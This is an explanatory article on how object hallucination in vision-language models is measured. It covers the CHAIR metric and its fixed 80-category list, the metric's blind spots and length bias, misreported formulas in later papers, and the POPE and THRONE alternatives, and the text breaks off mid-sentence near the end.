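# Fixed object lists and their replacements in measuring vision-language hallucination

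## What a hallucination metric has to decide

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and produces text. These models are used to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures, and run as parts of robots and software assistants. A common design connects an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, to a large language model, which writes the text. A smaller interface between them converts the encoder's numbers into a form the language model can take as input. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training. Developers first train only the interface, on pairs of images and texts from the web, and then tune the model on instructions paired with images. Such paired data is far scarcer than the plain text used to train a language model. The resulting model can write a fluent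 sentence about a kitchen whether or not the picture supports it.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image does not support, so leaving something out does not count as one. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR, the first automatic measure of hallucination, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They point out that captions are summaries and are not expected to list everything in a scene. They also cite research in which visually impaired users of automatic captions differed over whether they wanted a complete description or a correct one. Users who wanted a correct one would rather a caption leave out a bench than invent one. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) still follow this convention in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, where they define hallucination by the correctness of the output and ignore its coverage.

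*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the image, from factuality, which is agreement with what people know about the world. Under this scheme, a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids makes a factuality error. Object lists and most of their replacements measure faithfulness.

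### Four kinds of error

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the picture. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a model describes benches, a fence and some clouds that are not there. Attribute hallucination means giving a wrong property to an object that is in the picture. In the same example, the model calls the blossoms pink when they are another colour. Relation hallucination means misstating how objects are related, such as saying that one is to the right of another when it is on the left.

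Answer hallucination means answering a question about an image with something the image does not show. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a case from Flamingo, an early vision-language model. When asked what was visible out of a window, the model replied "a parking lot", although the picture did not contain the answer.

Models of 2026 still do this, especially when the question leads them into it. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 258 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human captions and labels for 80 kinds of object, and paired an object in each photograph with an absent look-alike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They tested ten models, five of them a second time with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and used a separate judge model to decide whether the replies were correct.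 Averaged over the fifteen runs, accuracy was 97.36% on whether the object that was present was there and 77.78% on whether the look-alike was there. Accuracy fell to 43.51% on questions that assumed the look-alike was there, such as which side of the picture the magazine was on. It was 72.76% on similar questions about a randomly chosen absent object, so much of the drop comes from the resemblance. For the five models tested both ways, reasoning lowered average accuracy on the hardest questions from 60.93% to 40.16%.

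The types are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Bai and colleagues file a wrong count under attributes, while Mickus and colleagues give miscounting its own label and add another for misread text. If a caption calls a taxi a bus, Bai and colleagues treat it as an object error because the picture has no bus, while Mickus and colleagues treat it as a mischaracterisation because the picture does have a vehicle. The annotators working for Mickus and colleagues often confused inventing a thing with misdescribing one. Two papers can therefore report different rates of "object hallucination" for the same captions even if both count correctly.

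### Errors the image contradicts and errors it cannot confirm

Ji and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the image, from extrinsic ones, which the image can neither confirm nor refute. Their example is a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror or a football on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, because the top is visible and neither object is on it. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because the drawers may well contain letters but the image doesn't show whether they do.

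Researchers disagree about whether a claim that cannot be checked against the picture counts as a hallucination, and the choice changes the score. The annotation guidelines of Mickus and colleagues generally count new factual information as a hallucination if nobody could verify it from the picture. "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error for a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, instead label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown", which does not automatically make it a hallucination. If hallucination means unsupported content, Mickus and colleagues have the more natural reading, and it suits a user who cannot see the picture and so cannot tell a guess from an observation. But it counts a harmless guess about a beach's location as heavily as a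 mention of a football that isn't there.

The terms have changed meaning in work on text-only models. *HalluLens* (2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with a model's training data. That definition doesn't help when a model mentions a chest of drawers in describing an image, so the older sense, from Ji and colleagues, is the useful one for images.

### Three decisions

To count hallucinations in image captions automatically, a metric has to determine which words in a caption name something checkable, what the image contains, and whether the words match the contents.

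Liu and colleagues break down hallucination of every sort in much the same way. In their definition, an output y to an input x expresses a set C(y) of atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. A reference world W fixes what is true, and a truth function T labels each claim c true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y). Their full scheme also specifies how much of W the model can see and which source prevails when sources conflict. Both are easy to specify for a caption of one photograph, since the model receives the whole picture and the picture overrides everything else. Choosing C(y) is never easy, and Liu and colleagues stress that every evaluation of free text has to do it.

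Extraction, the step that pulls checkable items out of the text, makes mistakes that no reader would. *CLOSE* (2026) gives the example of "vessel sink", a kind of basin, where CHAIR's word matching counts "vessel" as a boat. Rohrbach and colleagues had to take special care not to count "hot dog" as a dog. Hedges are harder still, because it is unclear whether a model that writes "possibly a cat" has claimed a cat. The guidelines of Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to ignore the hedge and check the claim it qualifies. Liu and colleagues exclude a merely "likely" claim from their definition unless the model commits to something falsifiable, such as a 70% probability.

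A metric can determine what an image contains from reference descriptions or from the image itself. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) finds that the most common automatic methods compare a caption with a reference, which for hallucination means human captions or labels. Newer, reference-free methods compare the caption with the image. References are convenient but incomplete. Rohrbach and colleagues found that people often leave objects out of their captions, and that COCO's labels cover "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables. Using only the labels or only the captions raised measured hallucination, mostly by counting correct mentions as errors.

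Finally, a metric has to decide which words in a caption match which objects in the record. "Player" in a caption should match "person" in the record, so the program needs a rule that allows this without also matching "peach" with "apple".

A fixed object list settles all three questions. The program checks only the words on the list and their synonyms. It treats the image as containing whichever listed categories the human labels or captions record, and a word matches if its category is in that record. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted their study to COCO's 80 kinds of object and gave "easier analysis" as the reason, but without the list they would also have needed separate methods to find the objects in a sentence, inventory the photograph, and compare the two.

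A closed-vocabulary metric can score only the words on its list. It also has no "unknown" verdict, so if a listed object is missing from the record, the program treats it as missing from the picture. An open-vocabulary metric can score any object the output names, but it has to answer the same three questions in another way. Fixed lists remain in use despite these limits. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still evaluates with CHAIR's official vocabulary, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, reports that no single faithfulness metric has become standard.

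### The gaps that Ji and colleagues named

Ji and colleagues made an early call for better metrics in the chapter on images in their survey. The survey first appeared in February 2022, but that chapter must be slightly later, since it takes its examples of wrong answers from a Flamingo paper of that April. One reason they gave was that CHAIR needs a predefined list of object categories, "which does not generalize well". The other was that they knew of no automatic metric for wrong answers in visual question answering, so researchers could not measure how often such answers occurred.

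In the same passage, Ji and colleagues recommend visual grounding, which means tying a phrase to the region of the image that shows it. They proposed it as a way to control what a model generates and so reduce hallucination, not as a way to measure hallucination. Others have used grounding in evaluation, some of them earlier. In *TIGEr*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built a caption metric on a learned model of text-image grounding and reported that it agreed with human judgments better than the existing metrics did. However, TIGEr scores a caption's general quality and does not count hallucinations.

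### Precision, recall and balanced accuracy

Precision is the share of the items a system picks that are right. Recall is the share of the items it should pick that it does pick. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct statements a checker passes and the share of wrong statements it catches.

The meaning of precision and recall depends on which items are counted. For a caption, the items are usually objects. Precision is the share of named objects that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption names. A model can get high precision by saying very little, and Bai and colleagues note that CHAIR is known to favour short captions for this reason. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* therefore reports the two together as F1, their harmonic mean. For a checker, the items are errors. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are wrong, and recall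 is the share of wrong statements that the checker flags. Balanced accuracy is useful here because most statements in a decent caption are correct. Given 95 correct statements and 5 wrong ones, a checker that flags nothing has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from coin-flipping.

### An invented example

Take an invented photograph, a human caption of it, and a model's description.

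- Image: a boy on a couch plays a brown guitar, and a dog sleeps on a rug across the room.
- Reference: "A boy plays a guitar on a couch while a dog sleeps on a rug."
- Output: "A boy on a couch plays a red guitar. A dog sleeps beside him, near a cat and a lamp."

The output has four mistakes. The cat and the lamp are object hallucinations, "red" is an attribute hallucination, and "beside him" is a relation hallucination. There is no answer hallucination, because nobody asked a question. All four are intrinsic, because anyone looking at the picture could see they are wrong.

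The output names six objects (boy, couch, guitar, dog, cat, lamp), and four of them are in the picture, so object precision is 4/6, or 67%. The picture as described contains five objects (boy, couch, guitar, dog, rug), and the output names four of them, so object recall is 4/5, or 80%. Neither figure would change if the output correctly said "brown" instead of "red" and placed the dog across the room.

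The human caption is accurate, but it contradicts none of the four mistakes. It does not give the colour of the guitar or the distance between the rug and the couch, and it does not rule out a cat or a lamp. A program that has only this caption can mark the cat as wrong only if it treats anything the caption omits as absent. The same rule applied to colours would also mark "brown" wrong.

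## CHAIR: counting errors among 80 kinds of object

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks a model's caption against human captions and the labels that COCO's annotators gave to the objects in each photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues built it because the caption scores in use in 2018, chiefly CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, could miss an invented object. Those scores measure how closely a caption agrees with captions that people wrote for the same picture, so a caption that gets enough other words right can score well despite an invention. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, the model Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", though there was no bench. Its caption had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a rival model's caption that left out the bench scored 0.54.

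### From words to categories

The program first splits a caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, so that "player", for instance, becomes "person". It ignores any word that is not on the list, even if the word names an object. Compounds such as "hot dog" have separate rules.

Next, the program determines which categories of object are in the photograph. COCO's annotators labelled the objects in each photograph by category, and the program uses those labels. It also runs COCO's five human captions for the photograph through the same lookup. A category counts as present if it appears in either source, and as hallucinated if the model's caption names it but neither source contains it.

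Each source includes objects that the other misses. If a model writes "table" for a coffee table, the synonym list maps the word to "dining table", which is not among the labels for that photograph. The word still counts as correct if one of the five people wrote "coffee table", because the lookup then adds "dining table" to the record. The labels can include objects that none of the five mentioned, such as a clock on the wall.

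Combining the sources can make CHAIR miss errors. If a coffee table is recorded as "dining table", CHAIR doesn't count an error when a model wrongly claims to see a dining table.

### The two formulas

CHAIR has a per-instance version and a per-sentence version:

CHAIR_i = (hallucinated objects) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIR_s = (sentences with a hallucinated object) / (all sentences)

Lower is better for both scores. The program finds three objects in the bench caption (a person, a cell phone and a bench), and one is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. CHAIR_s is 1 for that caption. Over a test set, CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

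In 2018 a caption was one sentence of about nine words, so "sentence" and "caption" meant the same thing. Current models write a paragraph, so the choice of unit now affects the score. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) divides by the number of captions, while *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) keeps the original wording and divides by the number of sentences. A paragraph with an invented object in one of its five sentences would score 1 under the first definition and 1/5 under the second.

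The invented output about the boy and his guitar reads, "A boy on a couch plays a red guitar. A dog sleeps beside him, near a cat and a lamp." The program recognises a person, a couch, a dog and a cat, but not the guitar or the lamp, because neither is among the 80 categories. The record contains the person, the couch and the dog, so the cat is the only error and CHAIR_i is 1/4.

Deleting the words "a cat and" from the caption lowers both CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s to 0, but the caption still gets the guitar's colour wrong, puts the dog on the wrong side of the room, and mentions a lamp that isn't in the image.

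### What CHAIR found in 2018

The first models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested were small by today's standards. Each paired an image-recognition network with a recurrent network that wrote the caption one word at a time. On the standard COCO test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't in the image, depending on the model. Absent objects made up 5.4% to 12.9% of all object mentions.

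Training a model to get a better CIDEr score often made it hallucinate more. For TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and CHAIR_s from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across the five models that had versions with and without this training, CHAIR_s rose in three, stayed at 17.7% in one, and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% in the other. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. Training a sixth model to write captions that resemble human ones lowered both scores, CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3 and CHAIR_s from 10.7% to 8.2%.

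Hallucination also increased when the test photographs contained pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. TopDown's CHAIR_s rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. This fits the explanation that models partly write what usually goes together. To examine this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food, the captioning model wrote "broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model had not predicted a fork, but it was the text-only model's first guess. Among versions of TopDown with different parts removed, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's guesses.

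Almost every model hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object, typically after words such as "sitting" or "on top of". Some of these may not be real errors, because COCO's labels are incomplete for the word "table". A side table that is in the image but not in any human caption would count as a hallucination.

One invented object can also alter the rest of a caption. For example, inventing a cat could lead a model to invent a chair as well. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from naming any listed object that was absent from the picture, and compared the results with its normal captions. The words after the normal caption's error differed 47.3% of the time.

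The paper that introduced CHAIR also tested whether the metric helps predict which captions people like. Workers rated captions by five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding 1 − CHAIR_s to METEOR raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.269 to 0.299. The same addition raised CIDEr's correlation from 0.282 to 0.321 and SPICE's from 0.248 to 0.277. The gains are consistent but small, and even the best combination predicts the ratings poorly. Because the workers rated captions by preference and did not mark which objects were missing from the picture, the test doesn't show how often CHAIR is right about a given word. Human checks of these word-level decisions came later, with metrics such as OpenCHAIR.

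### Errors outside the list and errors inside a category

CHAIR's most obvious failure is that it ignores every object outside the 80 categories. A model can invent a lamp, a guitar, a window and a tree in every caption and still score 0. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), which applies CHAIR to two datasets, notes that the calculation needs a predefined list of categories to recognise objects in the text. Using CHAIR on a new set of images therefore requires a suitable list and a record of which listed objects each image contains.

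This limits CHAIR's usefulness for comparing methods of reducing hallucination. If a method reduces invented cats and forks but not invented lamps, CHAIR will overstate how much it helped. CHAIR could also miss an increase in invented lamps.

CHAIR misses a second group of errors because its synonym list merges different things into one category. The list maps both "duck" and "goose" to "bird", so CHAIR doesn't penalize a model for calling a duck a goose. Broader categories hide more errors, and "person" is the broadest. *VIGOR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows a caption of a tennis match in which its method removed an invented tie, bench and ball but left the player's gender wrong. CHAIR would count that mention as correct because "man" and "woman" both map to "person".

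These groupings are hard to avoid, because CHAIR needs some way to match "player" to "person". A finer list would catch the goose error, but only if annotators had recorded the species.

Matching single words also causes errors because the program ignores the rest of the sentence. It counts "There is no dog in the picture" as a mention of a dog, so if the picture has no dog, it marks a true statement as a hallucination. Short captions like those of 2018 rarely mention what is absent, but a chat model that describes a picture at length is more likely to do so.

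CHAIR also cannot check attributes, positions or relations. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point this out in *OPERA*, though they call CHAIR a strong metric for whether objects exist. They added a test in which GPT-4 compared each sentence with detailed human descriptions of parts of the image.

### The reward for saying less

CHAIR does not penalize captions for leaving objects out, and a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name one that isn't in the image. A model that named no objects would have a CHAIR_s of 0, the best possible score.

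Even modestly shortening captions lowers CHAIR_s without making the model more reliable. Suppose a model gets 13% of its object mentions wrong, independently of one another. A caption with six mentions then has a 57% chance (1 − 0.87^6) of containing at least one error, while a caption with three mentions has a 34% chance (1 − 0.87^3).

CHAIR_i would stay at 13% in this calculation. In practice it also falls when descriptions are shorter, because models make more mistakes towards the end of a long description. Huang and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, at two length limits, using the same rule for choosing words. With at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), its CHAIR_s was 45.0% and its CHAIR_i 14.7%. With at most 64 tokens, the scores were 20.6% and 6.2%. They also scored parts of long descriptions separately and found more errors in the later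 parts.

Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between caption length and hallucination. Their models all wrote captions of roughly one short sentence, so there was little variation in length that could reveal a link. Even in these short captions, hallucinated objects tended to come late, at the sixth word on average.

The clearest example of the trade-off is in *Generate, but Verify*, by Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025). They trained LLaVA-1.5 to estimate the probability that each phrase it writes is unsupported by the image, and to go back and try again when that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model go back more often. They measured CHAIR on COCO and coverage (another name for object recall) on separate images from the AMBER benchmark.

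| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_s on COCO | CHAIR_i on COCO | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 50.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% |
| Threshold 0.003 | 37.0% | 10.3% | 52.2% |
| Threshold 0.0003 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 26.9% |

The strictest version has by far the best CHAIR score, but it names only about half as many of the objects in a picture as the unmodified model does. The middle version, which Wu and colleagues chose as their default, is an improvement because it makes fewer errors with no loss of coverage. Someone who does not want to be misled might still prefer the strictest version, but making that choice requires both the CHAIR and coverage columns.

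Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* that shortening captions is enough to lower CHAIR_s, so a fair comparison has to keep recall close to that of the unmodified model. Their method strengthens a model's attention to the image when that attention drops too low. On Qwen-VL-Chat, it lowered CHAIR_s from 46.6% to 40.8% and raised recall from 75.6% to 77.4%. A competing method lowered CHAIR_s to 31.0%, but recall fell to 72.4%. On LLaVA-1.5, another competing method raised recall from 78.9% to 81.8% but also raised CHAIR_s from 47.8% to 56.8%.

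Some papers pair CHAIR with BLEU instead of recall. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human captions, and is a weaker safeguard than recall. *Beyond Global Editing* (Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) reduces hallucination by removing certain directions from a model's internal states. As the number of directions removed per group rose from 1 to 64, CHAIR_s fell from 16.2% to 11.3%, but BLEU also fell from 15.6 to 12.7, a warning that the captions may have become worse in other ways.

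BLEU may not show whether a method kept the content of long descriptions. The simplest version, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of a caption's words that also occur in the human captions, with a penalty for captions shorter than the human ones. COCO's human captions are about a sentence long, so most words in a paragraph will have no match in them, and shortening the paragraph can raise BLEU-1. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s from 51.4% to 29.2% while BLEU-1 rose from 0.174 to 0.233. They take the rise as a sign of better captions, and it may be one, but when GPT-4o rated the descriptions for detail, the original model scored 6.09 and the modified model 5.81. The detail score rose slightly for the two other models they tested. Recall would have been more useful here than BLEU-1.

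### Formulas that changed in the retelling

Several papers describe CHAIR incorrectly, starting with the original. In it, Rohrbach and colleagues write that the metric calculates what proportion of the generated words are in the image, but their formulas calculate the proportion that are not.

Ji and colleagues repeat that sentence but mention only the human captions as the record, leaving out COCO's labels. Anyone who followed their description would build the captions-only version that Rohrbach and colleagues had rejected.

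*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* gives the correct formula, which divides by the number of objects in the model's caption, but the sentence below it describes the result as a proportion of "all golden objects", meaning the objects in the record. That proportion is a different quantity, which can exceed 100% if a caption invents more objects than the picture contains.

Huang and colleagues swap the two variants, defining CHAIR_s as a fraction of objects and CHAIR_i as a fraction of captions. They probably do this because they take the "i" to stand for "image" instead of "instance". In the example of the boy and the guitar, their formulas would give a CHAIR_s of 1/4 and a CHAIR_i of 1, the reverse of the original.

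Wu and colleagues describe CHAIR as one minus the intersection over union of the mentioned objects and the objects in the record. Intersection over union is the number of objects that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. This definition would penalise omissions, which CHAIR does not do. The difference shows up only when a caption leaves something out:

| Caption | CHAIR_i | Hallucinated objects / objects in the record | 1 − intersection over union |
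|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The full output about the boy | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The same without "a cat and" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A boy plays a red guitar." | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last caption names one of the three recorded objects. Its CHAIR_i is 0 because that object is present, while the other definition penalizes the caption for leaving out the couch and dog.

These mistakes probably did not affect the published scores. In the main comparisons by Huang and colleagues, every CHAIR_s figure is a multiple of 0.2%, as a share of 500 captions must be, and many of the CHAIR_i figures are not. So the scores match the original definitions, although the printed formulas do not. The scores from Wu and colleagues pass a similar check. On AMBER, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 named 51.0% of the objects in the record. Intersection over union cannot exceed that share, so a score of one minus intersection over union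 would be at least 49%, but Wu and colleagues report a CHAIR of 7.8%. Their appendix also gives the correct formula for AMBER.

People risk errors if they write their own program from one of these descriptions, or if they compare CHAIR_i scores from different papers without checking each score's denominator.

### CHAIR in 2026

CHAIR remains a standard test for methods that claim to reduce hallucination. In *VIGOR*, Chen and colleagues describe 500 randomly chosen images from COCO's 2014 validation set as the common setting. Jana and colleagues also used 500 images from that set, as Huang and colleagues had in 2023. The prompt is some version of "Please describe this image in detail", and CHAIR is sensitive to the prompt. The length limit is often 512 tokens.

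Many of these papers test LLaVA-1.5, so comparing its scores across them shows how much the settings matter. The figures below are for the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model, set to always choose the most probable next token.

| Study | Length limit | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huang and colleagues | 64 tokens | 20.6% | 6.2% |
| Jana and colleagues | 140 tokens | 47.8% | 13.0% |
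| Huang and colleagues | 512 tokens | 45.0% | 14.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 512 tokens | 51.4% | 14.5% |

Two of the rows have the same limit but differ by 6.4 points on CHAIR_s, and chance could explain a good part of that gap. If 45% of 500 captions contain an error, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, and different papers may sample different images. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because every method describes the same images, but small gains may still be due to chance. Cheraghian and colleagues are unusual in reporting the spread over ten runs. On MiniGPT-4, their method scored 21.01% on CHAIR_s (standard deviation 0.95) and the best earlier method scored 21.40% (standard deviation 1.00), a difference too small to mean much.

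CHAIR also works on newer models that fill in the masked words of a description over several rounds, in no fixed order, rather than writing from left to right as LLaVA-1.5 does. Chen and colleagues tested several, including LLaDA-V, which had a CHAIR_s of 32.7% at a length of 64 and 47.5% at 512. Their method, which first fills in the words that depend most on the image, lowered those scores to 24.8% and 42.4%. Coverage on AMBER rose from 35.4% to 39.8%, so the model does not seem to have lowered its scores just by describing less.

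Most of the comparisons still use open models from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They show which methods help those models, but give little evidence of how often the strongest models of 2026 mention objects that aren't in the image.

### The case for keeping it

CHAIR is still used partly because it is easy to run. Scoring a model's captions takes only a word list and a table of labels, so a researcher can rescore 500 captions after every small change to a method without running a second model or paying for annotation.

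CHAIR also labels each object it recognises as true or hallucinated, which shows developers which words are wrong, whereas a score of 6 out of 10 from a judge model leaves them to guess. Researchers use these labels for more than scoring. *MetaToken* (2024), which develops a hallucination detector for image descriptions, uses CHAIR to extract and label the objects in each caption. Jana and colleagues needed the same kind of label, rather than a single score per caption, to study when LLaVA-1.5 makes errors. They sorted about 3,000 object mentions by how strongly the model was attending to the image at that moment. In the group with the least attention, about 28% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with roughly 9% to 12% in the groups with more.

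Finally, CHAIR always gives the same score for the same captions and labels. A metric that relies on a commercial judge model can't be repeated exactly once the company withdraws the model. HaloQuest, a set of questions about images, originally used Gemini 1.0 Pro to grade the answers. By 2025 that model was no longer available, so Wu and colleagues had to grade with Gemini 1.5 Pro instead.

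## POPE and THRONE: keeping the list but using it differently

The obvious fix for a list of 80 objects is a longer list. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* describes how to apply CHAIR to nocaps, a set of photographs for testing captioning models on objects beyond COCO's 80. The photographs come from Open Images, whose labels cover 600 object classes.

CHAIR can't use those 600 classes directly, because "puppy" in the record has to match "dog" in a caption. Open Images arranges many of its classes in a hierarchy, so researchers can merge narrow classes into the broad ones above them. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* keeps the classes that have others beneath them and the classes that stand alone, for a total of 139. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) keeps only the classes that have others beneath them, for a total of 90. If both papers started from the same hierarchy, the shorter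 list lacks 49 standalone classes, and CHAIR will ignore any mention of them.

So the list began more than seven times as long as COCO's and ended up less than twice as long. It covers more kinds of objects, but its broad categories hide errors, just as COCO's "bird" category hides the error when a model calls a duck a goose. Someone also has to repeat the work for each new set of images. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that some studies use finer categories in these lists than others.

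Scores from different lists are therefore hard to compare. VinVL, a captioning model from 2021, had a CHAIR_s of 10.0% on COCO and 21.2% on nocaps photographs of unfamiliar objects. BLIP Large's score rose only from 8.8% to 10.5%. Part of each rise may come from the change of list, but both models were scored with the same list on nocaps, so the list alone doesn't explain why VinVL did so much worse there.

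### The prompt changes the score

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, kept COCO's 80 categories but dropped captions because of an experiment with CHAIR. They asked five models to caption COCO photographs, first with the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image" and then with "Provide a brief description of the given image". Each cell below gives the result for the first prompt and then the second.

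| Model | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% → 76.8% | 14.8% → 30.2% | 35.8 → 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7% → 62.7% | 10.5% → 18.8% | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% → 36.2% | 11.1% → 18.2% | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% → 31.5% | 6.7% → 9.2% | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 2.5% | 8.5 → 7.5 |

Switching from one prompt to another that means nearly the same thing tripled mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR_s and swapped the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_i. Li and colleagues conclude that CHAIR is unstable. Much of the instability is the length effect again, since four of the models wrote far more for the second prompt, while InstructBLIP kept to about eight words and its scores barely changed. But length doesn't explain all of it, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions and still had the lowest CHAIR_s of the four models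 whose captions grew.

### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues instead proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which the tester shows the model a photograph and asks, "Is there a [object] in the image?" The model answers in one word rather than writing a caption, so the tester has no object names to extract or synonyms to look up.

Li and colleagues chose 500 COCO photographs with more than three labelled objects and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test with 3,000 questions each. The random version picks at random from the listed objects missing from the photograph. The popular version picks the missing objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear alongside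 the objects present.

The two harder versions target the mistakes that models tend to make. Li and colleagues found that 42% to 55% of the objects that four of the models hallucinated were among COCO's ten most frequent. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

For the invented photograph of the boy and his guitar, a tester might ask "Is there a dog in the image?" (yes) and "Is there a cat in the image?" (no). The cat would suit the adversarial version if cats often appear with couches and dogs in COCO photographs. A model that answers both questions correctly gets full marks, even if it mentioned a cat next to the dog when captioning the photograph. The tester cannot ask about the lamp or the guitar, because COCO has no labels for them.

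The main score is F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0, even though it never reports an object that isn't there.

Three of the five models came close to answering "yes" to every question. MultiModal-GPT did so for practically all of them, and LLaVA for at least 95% in each version. InstructBLIP did best, with an F1 of 89.3% on the random version, 83.5% on the popular one and 78.5% on the adversarial one.

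To show that POPE is stable, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four phrasings of the question. Its F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIR_i scores over four captioning prompts. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test. All four F1 scores lay between 66.7% and 68.7%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes", and such a model's score would be the same for any phrasing.

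Even a one-word answer can be misread. One method ignores the text and compares the model's internal scores for the vocabulary entries "yes" and "no". But LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several entries for each word, differing in capitalisation and in whether they start with a space. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) examined a form of this method that compares two lower-case entries without the space, neither of which the model produced in 9,000 questions. On POPE's adversarial questions, it misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes" and gave an F1 of 76.1%. A check that included the right entries gave 82.2% for the same answers.

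Jayakumar and Thilak do not know whether any published result depends on the faulty check. They looked at six papers that report improvements for LLaVA-1.5, and none states how the answers were read. The adversarial scores reported for the unmodified model range from 73.5% to 82.1% across the six papers, and five of the papers report improvements smaller than the 6.1 points that the reading method alone can produce.

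### Reading free text with a language model

In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) also keep COCO's categories but return to free text. They prompt a model with "Describe this image in detail" and give the description, without the photograph, to a separate language model. For each of the 80 categories, they ask the language model whether the description says that such an object is in the image. They then compare the "yes" answers with COCO's labels to calculate precision and recall.

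A single judging model makes mistakes, so Kaul and colleagues put each question to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model, in three wordings. They keep a verdict only if all nine answers agree, which usually discards about 2% to 4% of verdicts. With 5,000 photographs and 80 categories, there are 400,000 verdicts for each model under test before any are discarded.

A language model reading a description can distinguish between mentioning an object and claiming it is in the image, which word matching can't do. In one of THRONE's examples, the model being tested describes a fruit display as inviting for shoppers. CHAIR's word matching turns "shoppers" into "person" and records a hallucination. The language model doesn't count one, because the text doesn't claim anyone is there. CHAIR also counts "toilet seat" as a mention of a chair.

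Kaul and colleagues checked THRONE and CHAIR by hand on 165 descriptions, with extra weight on cases where the two disagreed. They estimate that 4.3% of THRONE's judgements were wrong, against 8.8% of CHAIR's. The largest group of THRONE's errors came from COCO's category list. Its "tv" category includes computer monitors, but a language model given a text about a monitor will answer that it mentions no TV. CHAIR has a synonym list for such cases, but Kaul and colleagues deliberately avoided writing one.

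The output about the boy shows what adding recall does to the score. A correct reader picks out the same objects as CHAIR (a person, a couch, a dog and a cat), so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3. From the shorter caption "A boy plays a red guitar", the reader picks out only a person, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. Kaul and colleagues combine the two with a formula that gives precision more weight than recall:

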